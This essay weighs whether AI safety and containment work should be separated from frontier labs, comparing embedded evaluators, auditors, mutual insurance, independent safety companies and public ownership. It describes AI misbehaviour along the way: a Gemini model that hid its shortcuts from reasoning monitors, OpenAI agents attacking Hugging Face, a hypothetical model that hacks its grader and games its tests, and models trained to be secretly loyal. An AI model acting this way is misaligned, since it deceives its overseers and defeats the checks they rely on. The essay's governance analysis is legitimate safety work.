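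A separate safety organisation would be outside the lab's quarterly budget, but someone would still have to pay for its chips. If it relied on an annual grant from the lab, it would be in much the same position as the Superalignment team. An endowment, a levy fixed by law, or a court-enforceable contract for an exact amount of computing power would be better. OpenAI could have signed such a contract with its nonprofit parent in 2023 without moving any researchers to a separate organisation.

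### Helping capability and lending a good name

Safety research inside a lab may also do harm. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Ellen adds that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, and that managers can order safety researchers to do other work, with those who refuse at risk of losing their jobs. Ellen concludes that technical safety researchers should not work at the leading labs.

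Separation would do little about the first of these problems. If an independent institute published a better way to inspect models, every lab could use it in its products, whereas a lab that made the same discovery might keep it to itself. The institute could keep its results secret, but then they would not make anybody's models safer. The institute would have more control over findings about dangerous abilities, since its researchers could report that a model was close to a threshold without telling the lab's engineers how to push it further.

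An outside safety organisation might improve a company's reputation even more than an in-house team does, because the company can advertise an independent body's approval more convincingly than its own team's. Whether this misleads the public depends on whether the outside organisation can also publish its criticism.

Some people who replied to Ellen thought that leaving a lab would make things worse, because the lab would hire a replacement who was less skilled and less worried about safety, and its public relations would go on as before. They also argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive employees who take the danger seriously can change what everyone else thinks. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, also rejected Ellen's view and continued to list jobs at the labs.

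Some evidence suggests that opinions do spread this way. Korbak and colleagues write that Wang coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI progress, and that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The petition does not prove that Wang's presence changed anyone's mind, but an employee of a separate containment company would have had fewer chances to talk about the subject informally with OpenAI staff. Ellen could fairly reply that OpenAI continued to build more capable models.

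### Choices made in training

Opponents of separation often argue that training determines both how a model behaves and how much people can see of what it is doing. Later safeguards rely on that visibility, so an organisation that took over after training might inherit a model whose warning signs had already disappeared. Stuart Russell also starts with training when he objects to the idea of making an AI system safe after somebody else has built it.

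Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, which monitors rely on. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

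A containment company that received this model after training and monitored it by reading its reasoning would have found far fewer admitted shortcuts, and might well have concluded that the model had improved. To discover its mistake, the company would have had to know about the misplaced penalty or compare the model's reasoning with what it did. Better monitoring tools would not have helped if they all relied on the same reasoning.

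The case is strong evidence that somebody who understands safety has to follow training as it happens, but weaker evidence that this person has to report to the lab. Google's own staff made the mistake, and an outsider with access to the training code and records might have spotted it. Google used the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and because it published the result, other labs can follow the same rule. If Google had kept the result private, an outside monitoring company working for a rival lab could have spent months trusting reasoning that the rival had spoiled in the same way.

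### Access to the strongest models

Another objection to separation is that outsiders can only study the models a lab lets them use. The most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the strongest models, which labs use internally before anyone else gets them. A separate safety organisation might therefore do excellent work on models that lack those abilities.

The labs make this argument themselves. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research, it wrote that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often find difficult. The money went to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The sum is useful but not large by the standards of frontier research. METR's small team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in its Hugging Face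 investigation, so the whole grant would pay for the computing in about 19 investigations of that size.

Some safety work needs access to a model's internal activity as well as permission to run it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The team was turning to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text that people can read. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

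To build such a monitor, researchers need the model's weights and a view of its internal activity, neither of which is available to a customer who sends it questions over the internet. Researchers also benefit from working near the engineers who run the models, because a tool that works in a laboratory may be too slow or raise too many false alarms when millions of people use the product. An outside team could do the same work only if Anthropic gave it nearly everything an employee gets.

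People who want to build independent research organisations think access is a smaller problem than it looks. They argue that building the software and equipment for good experiments is harder, and that this work takes years and does not need next year's model. Donors and governments could pay for chips. Outsiders can also study every part of a model with downloadable weights. Such a model would be enough for a lot of research on methods, but less useful for deciding whether a particular unreleased model is safe.

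The labs also decide how much access outsiders get, so it is odd for them to cite lack of access as a reason against outside oversight. American law gives NRC inspectors access to every commercial reactor, and lawmakers could require the same of AI labs. Wider access does add risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights might steal them or be tricked by a thief. A lab trying to reach the higher security levels would want fewer people with access, and an outside organisation that needed full access would have to be at least as secure as the lab.

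Korbak and colleagues write that a lab's safety staff and outside experts depend on each other, because the staff see the risks before anyone else but rely on the experts to work out what to do about them. If that is right, a good arrangement needs people inside and outside the lab who can talk freely. The dismissals may have made this harder at OpenAI, whatever the reasons for them.

### Who feels responsible

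Separating safety work from capability work may lead capability staff to think that safety is somebody else's job. People tend to take less care when others share a duty, a tendency known as diffusion of responsibility. Something similar happened at Tokaimura, where JCO's manufacturing staff bypassed the company's safety division.

Several AI safety experts saw the same problem in OpenAI's Superalignment team. Two weeks after its leaders quit in 2024, they told The Information that separating the team from the rest of the company's research might have been a mistake all along, partly because this could create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, similarly called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" in their reply to Leike. Even Leike ended his resignation message by asking all of OpenAI's employees, not only those in safety, to bring about the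 cultural change he thought the company needed.

The Information was not entirely persuaded, noting that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power and that a new committee to advise the board on safety consisted of Altman and three other members of the same eight-person board. Integrating safety work with research can make engineers care about safety, but it can also leave nobody in a position to object.

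Whether separation is worth the risk of carelessness depends on how much the builders relax. Suppose a lab's own staff catch 90% of serious flaws, and an outside inspector catches 80% of the ones they miss. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the staff relax because the inspector is there and catch only 50%, the combined figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, the same as the staff alone. An inspector this good therefore helps unless the staff start missing at least five times as many flaws. That would be a surprisingly large lapse for people who still had a duty to check, but much less surprising if the lab had handed over the duty entirely and moved its safety staff out. The risk of carelessness is therefore a good argument against replacing a lab's own safety work, but a fairly weak one against adding a second layer.

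The inspector would be less valuable than these figures suggest if it missed the same flaws as the lab. This would tend to happen if it used the lab's own tests.

One person who replied to Ellen suggested that a safety department may not learn about everything the capability teams are doing, and that colleagues find it easier to dismiss a warning from somebody whose whole job is to worry than the same warning from an engineer who builds the models. Moving safety staff to another company would probably make both problems worse, unless that company had the power to demand information and stop work.

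OpenAI has since tried integration again. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research lead. The news came out on 10 July, when OpenAI's agents were already loose but the company did not yet know it. The reorganisation came too late to explain the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June, but the 2024 merger had evidently not ensured that warnings reached the right people.

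Responsibility can also become diffuse within a company that has no wall between safety and capability work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, and had divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people now handle different risks. This puts experts close to the work, but if a danger involves several subjects, as the Hugging Face attack did with its several causes, Jain might hear about it in parts, or only after somebody had noticed how the parts were connected.

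### Where safety ends and capability begins

The last objection is that nobody can divide the work cleanly. Much safety research also makes models more capable, so any rule for sorting it would misclassify some projects. 80,000 Hours calls the distinction "extremely fuzzy", in a passage that Ellen quotes, and admits to a rather poor record of predicting which research will help safety.

Safety work can also make models more capable. The Superalignment team, for example, aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. A program that could do alignment research as well as a person could probably also do research that makes models more powerful. Scalable oversight, a large part of the labs' safety work, uses AI to help people judge answers that are too difficult for them to check alone. Better judgement makes it easier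 to catch a model that is cheating, but it also lets a lab train the model on harder tasks. Labs may keep such methods private for that reason, and an outside institute would then have to rediscover them.

Capability research can also lead to safety research. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a forum essay, gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave confident nonsense when it did not know an answer. Even a company that only wanted to sell accurate answers had a reason to fix this, and would learn something about deception in AI systems by doing so. The essay argues that researchers cannot align a kind of AI they do not yet understand, and that they learned a lot once they had language models to experiment on.

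Critics of the essay argued that most capability work teaches people very little about how models work. One compared it to trying a new engine design and learning only whether it runs better or worse than expected, when opening the engine and putting sensors inside would teach an engineer far more. The essay's author answered that somebody has to build the engine first. Another reply described the disagreement as a choice between ten years to work on alignment, with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, and six years with it available throughout. Someone who thinks most useful research needs that kind of AI would choose the six years, while someone who thinks theory and preparation count for a lot would prefer the ten.

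This disagreement matters for how fast labs should build, but less for whether safety and capability work should be separated. Even if safety researchers need access to every new generation of models, they don't have to work for the company that builds them. Interpretability researchers, for example, can study the internals of another company's model if that company lets them.

Alignment shares much of its method with capability work, because both adjust a model by grading what it does, but security and containment share much less. An air gap or better protection for the weights doesn't make a model more intelligent, and most people could agree on how to classify such measures. A lab could therefore move security and containment into separate organisations without first deciding what counts as safety research in general.

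### Which tasks could move

A task is a good candidate for separation if the lab has a strong interest in the answer, an outsider can do the work without taking part in daily training, and the work does little to improve the model.

Incident investigation fits this description best. The lab may be at fault and may face a lawsuit, so it has a very strong interest in the findings. The event is usually over, so a slow outside investigation delays little except the restart. Outside investigators still need the lab's records and its engineers' help, and without a legal right to these they must accept the lab's terms, as METR did in August. Internal investigators are more vulnerable because the lab employs them. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had worked on its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, the next person OpenAI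 assigns to such an inquiry will know about them and may fear being dismissed too.

Release decisions can also be separated fairly well if the lab prepares the case for release and an outsider can refuse it. The lab then stays responsible for any harm, as a utility does after a regulator licenses its reactor. According to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson wants frontier releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". An outsider's approval would be one such layer. However, the outsider would depend on the lab for most of its evidence, and it might be too cautious because nobody would blame it for the lost benefits of a model it refused. The power to refuse would also have to cover the lab's own use of a new model.

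Both the lab and an outside tester should probably test each model. A lab has to test its models throughout training, because the results determine what its engineers try next, and no outsider could replace that. An outsider can repeat the tests that matter for release, using questions the lab has not seen. This costs more, but a second check does the most good here, provided the lab doesn't run fewer tests of its own. The outside testers would need to know how the lab trained the model, or they could make the mistake that was so easy to make in Google's case. They would also need a secure place to run the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a small testing company with a weaker network might have been worse at containing them.

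An outside organisation could take over the design and inspection of a lab's security more easily than its daily operation. Its specialists can plan the defences, try to break them and report what they find, and little of this work makes a model more capable. But the defences affect how every researcher works each day. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether an engineer may connect a new tool tonight or must wait until Monday. If a contractor always made engineers wait, researchers would soon look for ways round the rules. The trouble in July came largely from how OpenAI had connected its test machines and which alerts it chose to act on. To prevent it, a contractor would have needed detailed knowledge of the network and the authority to stop a run.

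Training decisions are the hardest to move to a separate organisation. Engineers make them constantly, and the same grades that teach a model to be useful in training also shape its aims. A company that handed these decisions to somebody else would no longer be developing the model itself. Outsiders can still check whether a lab follows particular rules. For instance, somebody with access to the training code could check whether the lab has penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, without choosing any of the grades.

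## Forms of separation, from internal teams to independent companies

Frontier labs have so far agreed to let outsiders check their safety work, but not take it over. Proposals for outside organisations to do this work, including containment, have not been put into practice. The arrangements differ in who pays the outsiders, who chooses them, what they may see and publish, and whether they can stop a release.

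### Internal teams and hired auditors

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by each company's board. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making it legally binding, but for now it is voluntary.

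The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

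Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. The list of deadlines has no date for finishing an audit and gives the auditor no power to delay a release. Only the internal team might do containment work, and it answers to the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". That objection is fair as the arrangement stands, because a company that disliked its auditor's questions could hire another.

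According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Developers can withdraw from the accord but not from this requirement.

Labs release models much more often than once a year, which weakens an annual audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least four METR assessments of new OpenAI models between February and November 2025. An auditor who came once a year would have seen most of those models only after their release.

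### METR's staff at Anthropic

Embedded examiners, who work inside a company with continuing access, can follow a model while the lab is training it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit some. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that he offered an outside team desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. The team could publish its main findings without Anthropic's editorial control and say what access Anthropic had refused.

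The following month six METR employees started work in Anthropic's offices. They use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. The nuclear industry's resident inspectors are another precedent, but both kinds of official act with government authority. METR cannot stop a release, though it can warn Anthropic's staff and then tell the public.

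Anthropic chose METR and supplies the workspace, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

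The harshest criticism came before METR's staff had moved in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them, and METR is too close to the labs. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

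METR's first results weaken the complaint about closeness, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host, on a subject that matters a great deal to the company. In November it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

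Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR could complain but could not stay if Anthropic ended the arrangement. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of entry would address the objection better than any further promise from the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

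OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge with a similar one on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with a separate job.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so when OpenAI's staff use it, and whether its written reasoning would reveal this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from grades on its work. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

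Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI find and correct problems. Of the four jobs, only this one is largely doing safety work rather than judging it, and the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

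Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace.

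OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which puts some pressure on OpenAI to grant the requests.

If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Transluce can't stop a release, but OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. An assessor with alarming evidence could therefore take it to people other than the managers who wanted to release the model.

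The main objection is that OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the "employee level" access in Altman's pledge with a pilot that appears much more restrictive, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

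Even limited access during development is useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Such tests also reveal little about the lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in making this argument. But the events of July support it, because pre-release checks would not have applied to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

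### What embedded examiners may publish

The right to publish matters more for examiners who cannot stop a release, because publicity is the main pressure they can apply. All the agreements let the lab remove some material, but the terms differ.

| Assessor | What the lab may remove | What the assessor may say about it | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether important findings depended on it | Some removals are hard to describe without revealing the secret |
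| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions | Nothing based on conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions had a meaningful effect on its conclusions | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

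EconoTimes describes a narrower right, under which Anthropic can redact only predefined categories of sensitive information. The difference may not be large in practice, because Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such a right works. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. That worry is reasonable, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might even share it. But the removals leave readers with little means of checking METR's verdict. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different verdict. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and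 Gyges's doubts about METR's independence make that harder.

Apollo's restriction on conversations could hide the most useful facts about an incident. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager saw an alert and ignored it. If no record proves this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but in July much depended on which teams had seen the warnings and how they interpreted them, which people may not write down.

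Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a larger gap. If OpenAI kept a dangerous model for its own use, the Safety and Security Committee would receive the complete findings, but the public would learn nothing from Transluce. The ban would cover the most important models if labs start keeping their best ones to themselves, as some employees have discussed.

Different terms and methods also make it hard to compare labs. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned of this problem with inconsistent methods and said that repeating a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions using a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can see how its access differed from that of others using the standard.

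### Bodies that the labs would run together

An organisation funded by several labs would not depend on the goodwill of any one of them. A forum writer named Mark proposes copying FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Each lab would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The labs' funding would allow the organisation to pay market wages, and the labs would also lend it safety staff to help write the audit rules.

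This body would check containment and other safety work without doing it. It could require every lab to have experts attack a model before release, so that no lab lost customers by being the only one to wait. The usual objection is that the industry would capture its own regulator. Mark replies that AI companies already have enormous influence through unseen lobbying, and that a formal process would include the government and outsiders. Staff lent by the labs would probably make the rules better informed, but they would be writing rules for employers they expected to return to. Much would depend on whether a government agency could enforce the body's findings. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, is backed by a regulator that can close a plant, but the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such regulator behind it.

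In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose using insurance instead. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so the labs would share the cost of each other's accidents. The insurer would enforce safety standards, arrange for members to review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. Trout and colleagues don't think ordinary lawsuits can do this. Courts are slow and lack the expertise, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

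As well as paying claims, the insurer would have to enforce standards or charge riskier members higher premiums, because sharing losses would otherwise make each lab less careful. Suppose six labs share all their losses equally, and one of them could spend $50 million to remove a 1% chance of a $6 billion accident. This would reduce the expected loss by 0.01 × $6 billion, or $60 million, so a lab that bore its own losses would spend the money. In the mutual, the lab would save only its sixth of the $60 million, or $10 million, and would rather not spend it. The other five would save the remaining $50 million between them, so they would have a strong reason to insist.

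An insurer can refuse to cover a release, but that would stop the lab only if the law or the lab's customers required insurance. The insurer also wouldn't contain anyone's models, although its pooled research might produce containment tools that all its members could use.

The main objection is that the worst accidents could cost more than the members could jointly pay. Insurance also works best when accidents are independent. Frontier models have similar designs and training, so the same flaw might cause accidents at several labs and lead to claims at the same time. Nuclear engineers try to avoid this kind of common-cause failure. The members would also be competitors, and might be reluctant to show each other how their systems had failed.

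### Independent safety companies and a national laboratory

The proposal closest to a separate containment industry is *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, an essay on an online forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The essay proposes that governments fund companies to build safeguards for such systems and forbid those companies to build the systems themselves. The safeguards would include sandboxes, tripwires that automatically shut down or isolate a model if it behaves dangerously, and monitoring that continues after release.

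These companies would have far more power than any of today's examiners. They could audit projects, order safety fixes and block unsafe deployments, and developers would need their approval to deploy any system. A charter like a central bank's would protect them from political pressure, and they would report to boards of scientists, ethicists and civil society representatives. The essay recommends sharing safety methods internationally while keeping sensitive code private.

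The essay acknowledges that AI labs compete hard for the best researchers, that some safety research overlaps with capability work, and that somebody would need legal authority to stop developers from avoiding certification. It called for governments to set up the first such companies by 2026, and that year is nearly over.

The essay says less about a conflict of interest inside the new companies. A company that built a lab's sandbox and then certified the model inside it would be judging its own work. If the sandbox had a flaw, refusing the certificate might mean admitting it. This conflict is smaller than a lab's, because the company would not profit from selling the model, but it is the same kind of conflict that the essay's proposal is meant to remove. One company could build the containment and another could certify it, but more people would then have access to the model.

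In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, proposed a public laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. The British government would fund it to test advanced AI, study how models work, and develop ways to control and contain them. Sentinel would advise a British regulator and eventually an international one. The institute thought that regulation and research had to be closely linked because no settled laws and theories yet explained AI models.

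Sentinel would do containment research and would need strong containment for the models it tested, but the labs would still contain their own models. Companies could share their code and other details voluntarily, or the law could require them to. Sentinel would keep some of its tests secret so that future models could not learn the answers in training. The institute also suggested requiring companies to put models above a certain level of ability through Sentinel's evaluations before supplying them to participating governments. That would give Sentinel some influence over government sales, though much less than the power to stop a public release.

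The obvious objection to Sentinel is the cost of keeping up with the leading labs. The institute pointed out that DeepMind was spending about £1 billion a year before it merged with another part of Google, and said that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter. The leading labs have grown much larger since then. Sentinel would also have to stay close to the frontier without advancing it, which is difficult for a laboratory trying to attract ambitious researchers.

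### Public ownership

Schneier and Sanders suggest that the American government should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, and divide each into two parts. One part would develop new products and work like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing it. The other would run the computers as a public utility, perhaps under local or regional ownership, with strictly regulated prices.

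The two parts would be research and computing, so neither would be a safety organisation. Schneier and Sanders do not say who would contain the models. The computing utility would be a natural choice, because it would run the machines and could refuse to run a model or to connect it to the internet. But someone would have to give it that duty and enough experts to carry it out, since utilities such as electricity companies do not normally monitor what their customers do with the supply.

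Taxpayers would fund the laboratories, and officials would presumably decide what to release. Schneier and Sanders hope that public control would also let the country limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, instead of letting companies race each other. Some readers who commented on the essay on Schneier's blog doubted that the current administration would act for the public good, and one distrusted all governments. A government that owned the leading labs would also have the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, so it would need an independent regulator at least as much as it does now.

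### One model under three arrangements

Suppose a lab starts training a model called Heron in February. In March, Heron learns to get higher scores by searching its test machine for the program that grades its work, and signs of this appear in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. The lab's staff begin using Heron in May. In August it passes its final tests because it recognises them as tests, and the lab plans to release it in September.

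Under the first arrangement, an auditor visits every January. Heron does not exist at the first visit, and by the second the public has been using it for four months. The auditor may notice that the lab's monitoring was poor and recommend improvements, which could help with the next model. Only the lab's own people could have stopped Heron, which would have required its safety team to notice the problem and its managers or board to listen.

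If the lab has embedded examiners throughout Heron's development, on terms like Transluce's, they begin reading randomly chosen transcripts in March. The chance that at least one of n transcripts shows the problem is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 39% for 500 transcripts and 95% for 3,000. A small team without good search software might easily miss the problem. If the examiners find it, they can tell the engineers, then the executives, then the board's safety committee, which can delay the release. If the committee decides not to, the examiners cannot warn the public while Heron remains an internal model. They can publish only after the release in September, and the lab may remove part of their evidence.

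An independent safety company with the powers described in the forum essay could stop Heron much earlier. It built the sandbox, and in March its tripwire cuts Heron off when the model touches the scoring program. The company then orders the lab to correct the grades before training continues. In May its authority is less clear, because it can block what the essay calls "unsafe deployments", which may or may not include use by the lab's own staff. In September it can refuse to certify the model.

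However, if the tripwire misses what Heron is doing, the company will see a clean record from its own equipment when it decides whether to certify the model. It may then approve the release more confidently than an auditor who had never seen the sandbox.

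## Whether one or many safety-focused developers would be safer

AI development is centralised when a single organisation trains all the frontier models in a country or group of countries, and decentralised when several do. Outside examiners could watch one frontier developer more easily than ten, but if the only developer made a serious mistake, no other developer would be in a position to do better.

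Both terms refer to the number of organisations training models, which can be quite different from the number doing safety research. A government could let only one project train frontier models and pay twenty institutes to study them, or five companies could each train models while relying on one institute for their safety methods. The argument that more groups will try more ideas, often used to defend having several developers, is a good reason to have many research groups but not necessarily many companies training dangerous models.

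Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares one project with several in the United States and its allies. They think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because one project would hold too much power.

### Racing

A developer with competitors may release models early or neglect safety to avoid falling behind. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), building very capable AI is faster and easier for people who disregard safety, and the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If four companies decide a training run is too dangerous but a fifth goes ahead with it, the four have done little to reduce the danger.

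A single project would have no Western rivals, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would reduce racing as much as one might expect. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products because customers want them.

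The last of these depends on customers being able to tell which products are safer and caring about the difference. In an online discussion of the note, one critic admitted switching to newer models because they were more capable, even though they blatantly lied.

The comparison also depends on how merging the developers would affect racing with China. A country with a long lead has time to slow down at a dangerous moment, so speeding up American development now could reduce racing later. Combining the West's computing power in one project might lengthen the lead. But China might centralise too, and a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. Davidson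 and Hadshar can't tell whether merging would increase or decrease racing with China.

### Power and somewhere else to work

A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have much weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the American government than several companies would, which would make each less of a check on the other. In the worst case that Davidson and Hadshar consider, a small group uses the project's models to seize permanent control. The group might do this by training the models to be secretly loyal to it, which few outsiders could detect.

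Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a government can reverse such policies, whereas a company must respond to its competitors to survive. Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a plan they think is close to strong enough.

Having several developers also lets safety researchers leave one and continue their work elsewhere. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 can look for work at other labs. If there were only one project, a researcher who objected to a decision would risk losing all access to frontier models, and might well keep quiet.

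### Checks inside a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether to centralise, but describes how an American government project could keep some of its safety staff independent. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. The team that estimated the risks would be separate from the people responsible for reducing them. Both leaders and technical staff could start an emergency pause. An employee who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve the complaint, not just record it, and a representative would speak for the employee to keep them anonymous.

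Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Effective compute measures training computation, adjusted for better methods. At the time, the labs' own policies called for new tests each time effective compute grew 2-fold at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic and 6-fold at Google DeepMind. If it grew 64-fold, these rules would require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

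Urgent reports would go through a system modelled on CRITIC, which the American government set up in 1959 to send intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have helped OpenAI, where the leaders of the response in early July 2026 still did not know what another team had seen in late May.

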